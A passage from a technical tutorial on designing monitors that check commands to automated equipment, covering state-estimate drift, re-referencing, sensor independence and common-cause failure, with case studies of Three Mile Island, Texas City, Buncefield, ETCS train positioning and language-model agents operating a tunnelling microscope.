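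Marsh's incident summary for chemical engineers, *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (2023), lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy. Within weeks of the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), which required plants with Westinghouse reactors to have procedures identifying the readings by which operators can recognise an open relief valve. It suggested the temperature of the discharge pipe, the valve position indication, and the temperature or pressure of the relief tank. It also told plants to instruct operators not to rely on one reading when another could confirm it.

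That mostly made better use of existing instruments. The permanent change was item II.D.3 of the action plan that followed the accident. According to the NRC's *Task II.D*, the item called for a control-room indication of the position of relief and safety valves at all plants with or seeking an operating licence. The agency clarified the item in NUREG-0737 in November 1980 and issued requirements. The NRC's *References and Guidance* lists the regulation with the heading "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position", and the word "direct" would have ruled out the 1979 light.

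A sensor can measure the result from outside the valve. EPRI, the US electric power industry's research institute, evaluated acoustic sensors that technicians attach to the outside of a valve or its pipe. Steam rushing through a valve is much louder than the background noise around a tightly shut one, whatever signal the control circuit has sent.

A command to close the block valve can also fail. The NRC required these valves to be able to close so that operators could isolate a stuck relief valve. But when the agency wrote *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability*, EPRI's programme had tested relief valves extensively and block valves only to a limited extent. A monitor that orders a backup action should also check that the action worked before it records the hazard as over.

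### A microscope that barely moved

In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents control of a microscope that can resolve individual atoms. The microscope holds a sharp tungsten tip just above a surface and measures the tiny electric current between them. The agents had to prepare the tip by pressing it lightly into the surface or sending voltage pulses through it, until the images showed a clear atomic lattice. This required clean patches of surface, which the agents reached using a "coarse walker", a motor that moves in small steps.

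During the experiments the walker jammed, and at first nobody told the agent. It noticed that something was abnormal and guessed that the walker had carried the tip off the crystal and onto the epoxy holding it in place, so it commanded longer moves. In making this guess, the agent assumed that the earlier steps had happened. Thousands of real steps might have carried the tip off the crystal, but the jam would have kept it near its starting point. The agent later recognised that its record contained commands and not physical position, so it couldn't be sure where the tip was, but it still did not diagnose the jam.

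The operator told the agent about the jam and raised the walker's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a common remedy. The agent could not change the voltage itself because its permissions excluded that setting for safety reasons. The agent then sent three commands of 2,000 steps each in the same direction. The researchers later compared the positions of impurities in images from before and after these 6,000 steps and found that the tip had moved about 6.5 nanometres, or roughly a thousandth of a nanometre per step. Many of the experiment's images were 50 nanometres wide, so this move would leave the tip over largely the same patch. The agent eventually finished the task anyway, and a human expert accepted the final image.

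In two other runs, the opening prompt disclosed the jam. Claude-opus-5 made four short moves, of 300, 500, 200 and 200 steps, and checked the result of each before continuing. In the run on the healthy walker, every move had been more than a thousand steps. Claude-opus-5 delivered a usable tip after 116 minutes of active operation. The researchers gave the same prompt to gpt-5.4-mini, which they had chosen as a weaker model. It started with moves of 200 and 500 steps but then repeatedly made moves of 1,000 to 3,000, made no other adjustment for the jam, and failed to deliver a usable tip. One run with each model is little evidence of how often either would succeed. The useful difference for a monitor is that Claude-opus-5 kept checking where the tip was, while gpt-5.4-mini kept sending long moves to a motor it had been told was faulty.

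The experiments also show that a command can have an uncertain effect even when the equipment is working properly. Claude-opus-5 sent two pulses to the tip, each 5 volts for one millisecond. The first left the tip with several competing points, and the second sharpened it. No single entry in a table of effects would have been right for both pulses. After such a command, the monitor should mark the affected part of the world state "unknown" until a measurement settles it.

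### When a device's own report is enough

In both cases, the monitor could query the equipment, but this helps only if the response depends on what happened. If a driver stores "drain closed" when it sends the command and returns that stored value when queried, the response is the same whether the valve closed or jammed. Adding it to the log therefore doesn't help the monitor tell which happened.

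Many reports lie somewhere between an echo and a measurement of the result. For the cell's feed pump, the possibilities are:

| What the report is based on | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The last command stored in the driver | The driver received the command | The pump never started |
| Power to the motor | The circuit switched on | The motor has seized |
| Turns of the motor shaft | The motor ran | The hose has a kink, or the supply is empty |
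| Flow through the hose | Liquid passed the meter | The hose leaks beyond the meter |
| Weight of the vessel | The vessel became heavier | The wrong liquid arrived |

The light at Three Mile Island was a "power to the motor" report. It was slightly better than an echo because it could have shown that a close signal had failed to cut the power, but it couldn't show that the valve was stuck. The microscope's step count was an echo. Whether a report is good enough also depends on the rule. A report that the shaft is or isn't turning may be enough for a rule that the pump must be off while somebody changes the hose, but the heater rule requires evidence that liquid reached the vessel.

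Device documentation doesn't always make clear where a reported value comes from, so the designer should find out by experiment. The door needs two short tests, both with the heater disconnected. In the first, a technician wedges the door open and sends "close door". If the device reports "shut", its report is based on the command or the motor rather than the door's position. In the second, the technician shuts the door properly, then pushes it open by hand without sending a command. If the device still reports "shut", it won't reveal changes that aren't caused by a logged command. To test a temperature reading, the technician unplugs the heating element and raises the set temperature. If the reported temperature rises anyway, the device is returning the setting.

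A common interface such as the Model Hardware Standard doesn't change this. As Cheng and colleagues point out, it can expose only the measurements that an instrument makes. If the drain valve has no position sensor, a standard "read" command can't report the valve's position.

Even a measured result is useless until something compares it with the expected result. The microscope agent received scan images as it worked, and the researchers later used images of this kind to measure the 6.5-nanometre shift. The operators at Three Mile Island had the pipe temperature. Both cases had a plausible explanation at hand, epoxy for the microscope and leftover heat for the pipe. A monitor should have the comparison fixed in advance. For example, if the scale does not show about 6 more kilograms after 3 minutes of feed, the monitor should stop treating the level as known. Normal readings also have to be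 well clear of the warning threshold. The 200 °F limit at Three Mile Island was of little use because the pipe already ran at about that temperature.

Finally, two different physical states can produce the same sensor reading, just as two different histories can produce the same log. In one run, the agent could find no clean surface, so the operator turned the sample holder 120 degrees by hand, a movement the software had no command for. Later images showed a rotation, but the crystal's lattice looks the same after every quarter turn, so the 120-degree turn looked like a 30-degree one. In another run, the operator loaded a deliberately bent tip without telling the agent. The agent saw unexplained spikes in the current and suggested that the tip had a second point, but it never identified the bend. Cheng and colleagues note that the available readings may not have been enough to identify a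 bent tip, in which case even a better agent would have needed a different measurement, such as viewing the tip under an ordinary microscope.

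## Calculating how fast the reconstructed state drifts

Jams and lost commands can suddenly make the reconstructed state badly wrong. It also drifts when every part works, because pumps deliver slightly more or less than their rated flow and valves seep. A designer can calculate how quickly this drift grows, and so how long the monitor can rely on its command log before somebody has to measure the real state.

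### The error recursion

For a single quantity x, such as a temperature, the linear model given earlier becomes

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + w(k)

The number a is the share of the present value that carries over to the next step, b converts the command u(k) into a change in x, and w(k) is the unmodelled disturbance, meaning any physical influence that the monitor's model leaves out. Subtracting the monitor's version, which has no w(k), from the real one cancels the command and leaves an equation for the error, e:

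e(k+1) = a e(k) + w(k)

If the disturbance never exceeds d in one step, the worst case is e(k+1) = a e(k) + d. Starting from an error of e(0), the error after k steps is then

e(k) = a^k e(0) + d(1 + a + a² + ... + a^(k−1))

When a is below 1, any existing error shrinks with each step. Suppose the vessel holds 8 litres of warm water, which loses 5% of its excess over room temperature every ten minutes. With ten-minute steps, a is 0.95. If draughts and a slightly inaccurate heater can add up to 0.2 °C of error per step, the error never exceeds d/(1 − a) = 0.2/0.05 = 4 °C, provided it started below that. At 4 °C, the error shrinks by 5%, or 0.2 °C, per step, which is the most the disturbance can add. An error in the starting temperature halves about every two and a quarter hours.

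The monitor gets this benefit only if its model includes the heat loss. With the simpler formula given earlier, the predicted temperature keeps rising while the real one levels off, so the error grows without limit.

When a equals 1, nothing pulls the error back, and it grows in proportion to time: e(k) = e(0) + kd. The liquid level behaves this way, as do the volume left in a vial and a count of motor steps. When a is above 1, the process is unstable and the error grows exponentially. A reaction that gives off more heat as it warms can do this. Here is the worst-case error for the same disturbance, 0.2 per step, starting from an exact record:

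| Process | a | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correcting | 0.95 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Accumulating | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Unstable | 1.1 | 3.2 | 33 | 607 |

Using better equipment to reduce the disturbance helps much less in the unstable case. Halving the disturbance doubles the time an accumulating quantity takes to reach a given error, but in the unstable process it only delays an error of 33 from step 30 to step 37.

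Acceleration accumulates twice, first into speed and then into position, so a small constant error in acceleration (a bias) produces a position error of half the bias times the square of the elapsed time. *AI-IMU Dead-Reckoning* (2019), which calculates a car's movements from motion sensors, gives this rule and warns of "potentially huge drift".

A bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The error would grow the same way if a monitor calculated a mobile robot's position from the forces it had approved.

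The squared rule doesn't hold indefinitely for navigation on the Earth's surface. A navigation computer subtracts gravity from its readings, and it works out the direction of gravity from its calculated position. As the position error grows, this correction becomes slightly wrong in a way that pulls the calculated position back toward the true one. *Fine-structure Raman interferometry with metastable barium for magnetically resilient inertial sensing* (2026) shows that for a stationary, level system, the error from an accelerometer bias therefore swings back and forth within limits. The swing can be large, about 13 kilometres for a bias of 0.01 m/s². A bias in the gyroscope, which measures rotation, still produces an eastward error that keeps growing.

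### Bias and random error

Suppose a syringe pump delivers 400 doses. If every dose is 0.05 mL too large, the total is 20 mL too large. If the doses instead have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 mL, the errors partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only 0.1 × √400 = 2 mL.

*The Balloon-borne VLBI Experiment (BVEX) Radio Telescope and Position Tracking System* (2026) derives the square-root growth of accumulated error for an accelerometer on a balloon-borne telescope. Squaring a sum of n errors gives the square of each error plus the products of every pair. If the errors are independent and average zero, the products average zero too, so the variance of the sum is n times the variance of one error. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it grows with √n.

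This calculation assumes that the dose errors are independent. If a warm morning makes every dose before noon slightly too large, those errors add up like a bias. The typical total error is 2 mL, but it can be larger, so a designer might allow three standard deviations, or 6 mL, which a normally distributed total error exceeds about once in 370 runs. If the pump has both the bias and the random error, the allowance for 400 doses is 20 + 6 = 26 mL.

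A short test can easily miss the bias. After four doses, the accumulated bias is 0.2 mL, which equals the standard deviation of the accumulated random error. Weighing 100 doses together gives the average dose to within about 0.01 mL, which is enough to reveal a bias of 0.05 mL. The designer can then subtract the bias in the model.

However, the bias may change after calibration. *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023) gives the rates at which errors grow in a position calculated from acceleration. If a flight lasts ten times as long, the position error from random noise grows 32-fold, the error from a fixed bias 100-fold, and the error from a wandering bias 316-fold. On a long run, the stability of a sensor or pump can therefore matter more than its accuracy at calibration.

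### How long the vessel's record lasts

The cell's pump delivers 2 litres a minute, accurate to 2%, and up to 0.05 litres a minute may leak through the valves in an unknown direction. While the pump runs, the level error grows by at most 0.02 × 2 + 0.05 = 0.09 litres a minute. While the pump is off, only the leak adds error, at most 0.05 litres a minute. If the designer allows an error of 3 litres, the reconstructed level stays within that limit for at least 33 minutes of pumping or 60 minutes idle.

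The pump can fill the whole vessel in ten minutes, so 33 minutes of pumping would take several batches, with some draining between them. This calculation leaves out the errors that draining adds. In a single batch, 8 minutes of pumping uses 0.72 litres of the allowance, and the remaining 2.28 litres last 45 minutes with the pump off.

Before approving any command, the monitor must shift its estimate in the dangerous direction by this *error bound*, the largest gap between estimate and reality that the design assumes possible at that moment. The overflow rule guards against too much liquid, so the monitor approves a request for t minutes of feed if L + 2t + 3 ≤ 20, where L is the recorded level. It should use the full 3 litres from the start, because a leak can keep filling the vessel after the last command, and refusing further commands won't stop it.

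The heater rule is meant to prevent heating with too little liquid, and each heater run has a known length. The monitor can therefore subtract the error so far, E, and the leak during the run from the reconstructed level, L. With the pump off, a heater run of h minutes passes if L − E − 0.05h ≥ 5.

Suppose a technician confirms at noon that the vessel is empty, and the monitor approves 3 minutes of feed. At 12:03 the record shows 6 litres, with an error of up to 0.27 litres. The monitor can approve 14 minutes of heating, but not 15. If the heating request arrives at 12:30 instead, the record still shows 6 litres, but the error may have reached 1.62 litres, so the vessel may hold as little as 4.38 litres. The monitor must then refuse even a short run of heating.

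### Re-referencing intervals

*Re-referencing* means resetting the recorded state to a measured value, which removes the accumulated drift. For a quantity that accumulates, the longest safe interval is

T = (E_max − E_0)/d

where E_max is the allowance, E_0 is the error of the measurement itself, and d is now the error per minute. If a technician reads the level from a mark on the vessel to within 0.3 litres, the intervals fall to 30 minutes of pumping or 54 minutes idle.

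A larger allowance means fewer interruptions but leaves less of the vessel usable. With 3 litres set aside, the recorded level cannot go above 17 litres. With 1 litre set aside, it can reach 19, but somebody has to measure the actual level after 20 idle minutes.

A self-correcting quantity may never need to be measured again. In the warm-water example, the error stays below 4 °C, so a rule that allows an error of 5 °C can use the calculated temperature for as long as the calculation's assumptions hold, but a rule that allows only 3 °C needs a measurement after four and a half hours.

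A monitor that calculates position from acceleration needs to correct its speed as well as its position. After a minute with a bias of 0.01 m/s², the calculated speed is wrong by 0.6 metres a second. If the monitor resets only the position, the next minute adds 54 metres of error, 36 from the leftover speed error and 18 from the bias. Stopping the robot lets the monitor reset the speed to zero, but the position still has to be measured.

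The monitor also needs a fixed response for when a measurement doesn't arrive in time. In the cell, this can be the same response as after a restart. When the measurement does arrive, the monitor should record how far it was from the calculated level. If the gap is larger than the error bound, the designer's d was too small or something broke, and some approvals since the previous measurement may have been wrong.

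### Trains and track beacons

Railways have used this method for years. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train calculates its position as a distance from the last track beacon, or *balise*, it passed, and measures that distance mainly from the rotation of its wheels. *Performance Requirements for Interoperability* (2023), by the signalling manufacturers' group UNISIG, sets the official limit on the error at 5 metres plus 5% of the measured distance, in either direction.

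Europe's Rail's *Operational requirements and system capabilities of an ASTP system* (2025) adds the error in the beacon's recorded location, which corresponds to E_0 in the vessel formula. With a location error of 5 metres, the train's front may be 10 metres from its calculated position at the beacon and 60 metres off a kilometre later. The next beacon resets the error to 10 metres. Beacon spacing therefore sets the maximum error, and engineers can place beacons closer together where trains need more precision.

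A train can also miss a beacon. According to *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a manual from the European Union Agency for Railways, a missing beacon in a group or a message that the train can't decode may trigger a read error. If beacons are a kilometre apart and the train misses one, the possible error reaches 110 metres before the next reset. To tolerate one missed measurement, a designer has to include the extra drift in the allowance.

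The train uses the whole range of possible positions, not just the best estimate. The range affects where the train must slow down and when the system can release track for other trains, so a wide range causes delays. The ERTMS Users Group's *Localisation Performance Requirements from use cases* (2019) distinguishes these delays from the dangerous case, in which the train's real position is outside the calculated range and nobody detects the error. In the cell, an error bound that is too large similarly causes unnecessary refusals, while one that is too small can cause wrong approvals.

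The official requirement isn't precise enough for every task. For parking and coupling trains, the ERTMS Users Group wants an error of no more than 1 metre, but the official limit of 5 metres plus 5% allows a 5-metre error even at the beacon. Re-referencing more often doesn't help, because it doesn't reduce that fixed 5-metre allowance.

The percentage depends on assumptions about the wheel. *Making Agile Development Processes fit for V-style Certification Procedures* (2019), which uses a train odometer as a case study, assumes a perfectly circular wheel with a constant radius and negligible slip. But wear reduces the radius. A wheel 1% smaller than its recorded size turns more often, so the odometer counts about 1,010 metres for each kilometre travelled. This error is a bias, and it is well within the 5%.

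Slip is harder to handle. If the wheels lock under braking, the train can slide 200 metres while the wheel sensor records no movement. The position error grows by 200 metres, but a bound calculated as 5% of the measured distance doesn't grow. Checking the wheel data for implausible accelerations is of limited use, because *Robust Odometry using Sensor Consensus Analysis* (2018) found that the accelerations caused by slip were generally within the train's normal range.

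ETCS trains therefore carry additional sensors, and UNISIG requires the equipment to calculate a safe range even when it malfunctions. In *Interval-Based State Estimation for Safe Train Positioning*, Druet, Bilenne and colleagues (2006) developed a method for calculating such ranges with extremely high confidence.

### Counting steps from a home switch

Many 3D printers, milling machines and laboratory robots use stepper motors, which turn by a fixed angle for each electrical pulse. The controller calculates position by counting the pulses it has sent. Texas Instruments (2014) points out that the count is useless without a known starting position. In the typical design it describes, the motor turns until a flag on the shaft reaches an optical sensor, and the controller then sets the count to zero, a procedure engineers call homing.

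A stepper motor's ordinary error doesn't accumulate. An unloaded motor that follows every pulse is about as accurate after a million steps as after one. *Open loop step motor error sources* reports that manufacturers put this error at 3% to 6% of a step, or about 0.09 degrees for a motor with 1.8-degree steps. Friction and load increase it.

Errors from missed steps accumulate in jumps. Machine Design's *Avoiding step loss* describes a motor with too little torque that starts only after missing four full steps. If each turn of a 200-step motor moves a carriage 8 millimetres, the ordinary error is about 0.002 millimetres, while four missed steps put the carriage off by 0.16 millimetres. Another stall adds another jump. Because the error doesn't grow at a steady rate, a time limit alone is a poor guide to when the machine needs homing.

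Controllers therefore recommend homing after certain events. Grbl, a program that controls milling machines and similar equipment, recommends it after the machine hits a limit switch or resets while moving, because the sudden stop has probably made the recorded position wrong. If Grbl rejects a move because the destination is out of range, the machine keeps its position and needs no homing. Likewise, a command monitor adds no error of this kind when it refuses a command before the machine receives it.

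After a restart, the step count may also no longer match the motor's position. The *Endstop Phase* documentation for the 3D-printer software Klipper explains that, on ordinary motor drivers, Klipper can work out the motor's phase (its place in the repeating cycle of steps) by counting commanded steps, but only if the driver and the controller always reset together.

A machine can stall without raising an alarm. FarmBot's *Stall Detection* gives the example of a gardening robot that gets caught on tomato vines and would carry on working from the wrong position if it couldn't detect the stall. Opentrons' Flex laboratory robot compares the intended motor movement with the actual one. If it expects two turns and measures one, it reports an error and asks for recalibration. A machine without such a check should home at regular intervals as well as after known events, to limit how long a stall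 can go unnoticed.

The monitor should reset its error bound only after the homing switch has changed state, because not every homing command measures the position. SEW-Eurodrive's *Homing mode*, from a manual for industrial drives, describes two methods. One moves the motor to a switch and sets the position to zero there. The other defines the current position as zero without measuring anything. If the monitor treated the second method as re-referencing, it would reset its error bound while the real error remained.

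### Disturbances larger than the bound

Every error bound depends on the disturbance staying below d. If it doesn't, the calculation won't show it, because neither the estimate nor the bound uses any information from the machine.

A railway accident in Wales involved an assumption of this kind about braking. On 21 October 2024, a passenger train due to stop in a passing loop at Talerddig ran about 1,080 metres past its stopping point and collided with an oncoming train, and a passenger died. The UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) found that the safety model for the signalling assumed a predictable braking rate whatever the grip between wheel and rail. The system's continuous supervision had also allowed smaller safety margins. The report lists the mismatch between this model and the trains as a possible underlying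 factor.

Grip was low on the approach to the loop, but not exceptionally so for that area in October. The train had two systems for putting sand on the rails to improve grip, but neither dispensed any. The automatic one probably had electrical faults, and the driver didn't activate the manual one. Beyond the loop, exceptionally poor grip and a steep downhill slope kept the train from slowing even with its brakes on.

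The operator had routinely checked the automatic sander with a test button, but RAIB found that the sander could pass this test with faults that would stop it from working in service. A designer who measures d on a clean, newly serviced machine can make a similar mistake. The ERTMS Users Group is stricter about train positioning. It counts ice, snow and leaves on the rails as normal conditions, and excuses a train from the accuracy requirement only when a sensor's hardware fails.

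Suppose a piece of grit holds the cell's drain valve slightly open and 0.5 litres a minute escape, ten times the assumed leak. The leak uses up the 3-litre allowance in 6 minutes. After 20 idle minutes, the vessel has lost 10 litres, but the monitor's error bound has grown by only 1 litre. The monitor may then approve turning on the heater while its element is uncovered.

It is more practical to set d from the worst conditions expected in normal use, including worn valves and a pump due for service, than from the worst leak physically possible. A fully open drain removes at least 2 litres a minute, so a d that covered it would use up the 3-litre allowance within 90 seconds, and the monitor would block almost all heating. The designer should list the larger disturbances that the bound leaves out, such as a drain stuck open, and provide a measurement that can detect each one.

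## Giving the monitor sensors of its own

The monitor needs at least one reading that comes from the vessel itself, and the right one depends on the harm each rule is meant to prevent.

### Measuring close to the harm

The heater rule exists because the element overheats when no liquid covers it. A designer could measure the temperature of the element, the presence of liquid at its height, the weight of the vessel, the flow through the feed hose or the current in the pump's cable. Each measurement is a less direct check for overheating than the one before it, so more faults can go undetected.

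For the liquid level, the practical choice is usually between three sensors:

| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Float switch just above the element | Whether liquid reaches that height | The amount of liquid; a float that residue has glued in place |
| Weighing cell under the vessel | Total weight | A change in the liquid's density; a tool left on the lid; a stiff hose that carries some of the weight |
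| Flow meter in the feed hose | Liquid that has passed the meter | Leaks, draining, and anything a person pours in |

Differences in density can cause large errors. A monitor that counts every kilogram as a litre gets the volume of water right, but 20 litres of ethanol weigh only about 16 kilograms, so it would allow another 4 litres into a full vessel. With a strong brine at 1.2 kilograms a litre, a reading of 5.5 kilograms means only 4.6 litres, and the monitor would allow heating with the element partly uncovered.

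The flow meter would catch the kinked hose because it measures the real flow instead of relying on the pump's rated flow. But it doesn't measure level, so the monitor still has to estimate that by adding up the flow. The estimate drifts, because a meter that is off by 1% adds 0.2 litres of error for every 20 litres pumped, and leaks add more.

The rules also require different kinds of measurement. The monitor needs a quantity to decide whether 3 more minutes of feed will fit, and the weighing cell provides it. The heater rule depends only on whether the liquid has reached a certain height, which a float switch can detect for almost any liquid. A sensible set of sensors is therefore a weighing cell, a float switch just above the heating element and another near the rim.

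The designer should also choose which reading a cut cable gives. If liquid closes the lower switch's contact, a cut cable reads as "no liquid" and the monitor blocks heating. Liquid should open the contact of the switch near the rim, so that a cut cable reads as "full" and the monitor blocks feeding.

### Leaving time to stop

A correct reading doesn't help if it arrives too late. Suppose the weighing cell's reading can be 10 seconds old because the cell averages out vibration, the monitor takes a second to react, and the pump needs 3 seconds to stop. The pump delivers almost half a litre in those 14 seconds, so the monitor has to order the stop by the time the reading reaches 19.5 litres.

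The monitor has much less time to act with the heater. If it loses no heat, a half-kilogram steel element running dry at 2 kilowatts warms by about 8 °C a second, or 240 °C in half a minute. The liquid's thermometer would barely register this. The float switch is better because the monitor can read it before the heater starts. A fast temperature cut-out on the element could then shut the heater off if the liquid drains away during a run.

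A formal proof of the monitor's logic may leave out this timing. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) describe a safety function that stops a wheeled nuclear-inspection robot when a laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They proved that whenever the program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. The proof sets no time limit because their proof tool can't express one. At half a metre a second, a robot covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The physical robot stopped every time in their laboratory tests, so the evidence about timing comes from those tests rather than the proof.

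### Texas City: a gauge that covered five feet of the tower

A sensor's range has to include dangerous values as well as normal ones. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot (52-metre) distillation tower after maintenance. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the tower's level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet.

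That was enough for the written procedure, which called for about 6.5 feet of liquid. But operators often filled the tower higher during a restart, because a low level could damage the furnace. In 15 of the last 19 restarts, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range.

On the day of the accident, liquid flowed into the tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let it out was closed. The transmitter's calibration was also wrong, so its reading slowly fell as the tower filled:

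| Time | Level shown (feet) | Actual level (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 | 8.0 | 140 |
| 13:04 | 7.9 | 158 |

Ten minutes later, liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower and forced open the relief valves. It then erupted from a vent stack, and the vapour exploded at 13:20, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The tower had a separate high-level switch, set at 7.9 feet, which should have sounded during the night. It did not, and the operator at the control board took this as confirmation that the level had dropped. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to read.

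However, the control system had figures for the flow into and out of the unit. If liquid enters a vessel and none leaves, the level has to rise, so a falling reading must be wrong. The operators needed only the direction of the change to detect this, not an exact calculation. But the two flows were on different screens, the system didn't calculate the balance, and the restart procedure didn't tell anyone to calculate it. The CSB notes that operators had lacked the same calculation before an explosion at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had recommended adding it to control displays where appropriate.

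A flow meter is therefore a poor substitute for a level sensor but a good check on one. The monitor should also treat a reading at the top of a sensor's range as a minimum. During the night, the Texas City transmitter had read 99%, which should have meant 8.95 feet, when the level in the tower was already 13.3 feet.

### A checklist for independence

A second sensor adds little protection if the fault that misleads the equipment also misleads the monitor. Designers can check for this one item at a time:

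| Item | What the cell needs | What can go wrong if the item is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing element | A weighing cell that the pump's controller doesn't use | One stuck sensor misleads both |
| Mounting | Separate supports and openings | Dirt blocks a side tube that holds two level probes |
| Wiring | A separate cable straight to the monitor | One loose plug disconnects both |
| Power | A separate supply | A sagging voltage shifts both readings |
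| Calibration | Different reference weights, on different days | One wrong weight puts the same error in both |
| Software | Conversion from raw signal to litres inside the monitor | One faulty update changes both |

Two sensors can pass every item and still fail together if they work the same way. Two identical float switches may stick in the same residue, but a float switch and a weighing cell probably won't fail for the same reason.

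The design in *Safe-ROS* meets only part of the list. The safety function runs as a Java program outside the robot's main software, which uses Python and C++. But both run on the same computer, use the same laser scanner, and rely on the same unverified software to flatten the scanner's three-dimensional data into a two-dimensional scan. If an obstacle disappears in that conversion, neither the navigation software nor the safety function can react to it. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and say the two systems should be "independent, diverse, and segregated" in a final deployment.

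### Buncefield: two sensors, one maintenance regime

At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, Tank 912 had a gauge that sent its petrol level to the control room, and an independent switch, set higher, that was meant to sound an alarm and close the incoming pipelines. *Buncefield*, a report on the causes by the UK regulators for major industrial hazards (the COMAH Competent Authority), describes what happened.

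The tank, which could hold 6 million litres, began to fill on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and its reading stayed flat while the petrol kept rising. The gauge also drove three high-level alarms, so none of them sounded. The independent switch didn't work either. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but nobody had fitted one. The company that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering.

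Petrol was overflowing by 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after 06:00. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Five companies later had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to the HSE's *Buncefield response*.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices with unrelated faults, but the same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch. The depot also kept poor records of faults in both. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and none of these failures was in the defect log. Staff relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action. The checklist should therefore cover maintenance too. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), an industry group's guide, warns that one team may end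 up designing, changing and maintaining both control and protection. It recommends separate documents, procedures and, preferably, engineers.

Comparing flow with level could also have helped here. Later versions of the gauge's software could raise an alarm when the level reading didn't match the filling data. A tank filling at 550 cubic metres an hour gains about 92,000 litres in ten minutes, so a level reading that stays flat for that long is suspicious unless petrol is leaving just as fast.

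The supervisors would have struggled to make this comparison. They had no direct reading of the flow in the pipeline that was filling Tank 912, and shortly before the explosion the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. They could in theory have calculated the flow from how fast the tank was filling, but this was difficult, and a flow calculated from the level gauge's readings can't be used to check the gauge. For the same reason, the cell's monitor needs a flow reading that doesn't come from the weighing cell.

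### What the standards require of shared sensors

IEC 61511 is the main safety standard for automatic protection in process plants such as refineries. iTeh Standards' *IEC 61511-1:2016* lists sensor selection and measures against common-cause failures among the edition's subjects. A common-cause failure is one event that disables or misleads several supposedly separate parts at once. The 61508 Association says the standard's separation requirements cover sensors, wiring, the computer that makes the decision, and the valves or motors that carry it out.

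The standard discourages shared sensors but doesn't always ban them. According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, it does rule them out when the failure of a single component would both start the dangerous event and stop the protection from acting.

This could easily happen in the cell. Suppose the pump's controller fills the vessel until a level probe reads 10 litres, and the monitor uses the same probe. If the probe sticks at 8, the controller keeps pumping until the vessel overflows, and the monitor doesn't stop the pump because it also reads 8. If the controller used a timer instead of the probe, a stuck probe would disable the protection but wouldn't cause the overflow. That is less dangerous, but still worse than a separate sensor.

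According to Kenexis, the standard also lets a designer credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in accident risk. A backup controller that takes over when the main one fails doesn't count as redundancy. A monitor that relies entirely on the pump controller's readings deserves similar caution, no matter how carefully someone has verified its rules.

Robot standards address the problem by specifying which faults a safety function must tolerate. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) summarises the requirements of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots. The robot's safety functions must reach performance level d with a Category 3 structure under ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, or an equivalent level under another standard. This means that no single fault may disable a safety function,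 and the robot must stay in a safe state until somebody corrects a detected fault.

By this test, one weighing cell isn't enough even if only the monitor uses it, because a single fault could disable the overflow protection. But the rule doesn't require all the hardware to be separate. Texas Instruments, which sells the processors, describes designs that put one or both safety channels inside the robot's main processors. Its summary cites the 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1. ISO revised that standard in 2023 and ISO 10218-1 in 2025, so designers should take the required level for each safety function from the current editions.

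A small laboratory cell may not fall under either standard, but its designer can still ask the same two questions: could one failure both cause the harm and keep the monitor from detecting it, and would any single fault disable the protection?

### Calculating common-cause failure

Suppose the weighing cell and the float switch near the rim each fail on 1% of demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the monitor needs the sensor to prevent an overflow. If either sensor can stop the pump, the vessel overflows only when both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is

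0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now suppose 5% of each sensor's failures come from causes that disable both at once, such as a power fault. Engineers call this share the beta factor. Shared causes disable both sensors on 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of demands, or 0.05%. Both sensors fail separately on (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.00009 of demands, or 0.009%. The total is about 0.06%, six times the figure for independent sensors.

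| Design | Chance that every sensor fails on a demand |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% |
| Two sensors, no shared failures | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, 5% of failures shared | 0.059% |
| Three sensors, 5% of failures shared by all | 0.050% |
| Two sensors, 1% of failures shared | 0.020% |

A third sensor barely helps, because most of the remaining risk comes from causes that would disable all three sensors. Giving the two existing sensors separate power supplies and cables could reduce the risk much more and would probably cost less.

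The 5% is the least reliable number in the calculation, because few laboratories will see enough double failures to measure it. Designers usually have to estimate it from a checklist like the one above. The 1% assumes that somebody finds and repairs broken sensors. The Buncefield switch was already out of action when the tank began to fill, so the pair gave no more protection than the gauge alone. Only regular proof tests reveal a fault like that. The calculation also leaves out deliberate attacks.

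### Cost, upkeep and false alarms

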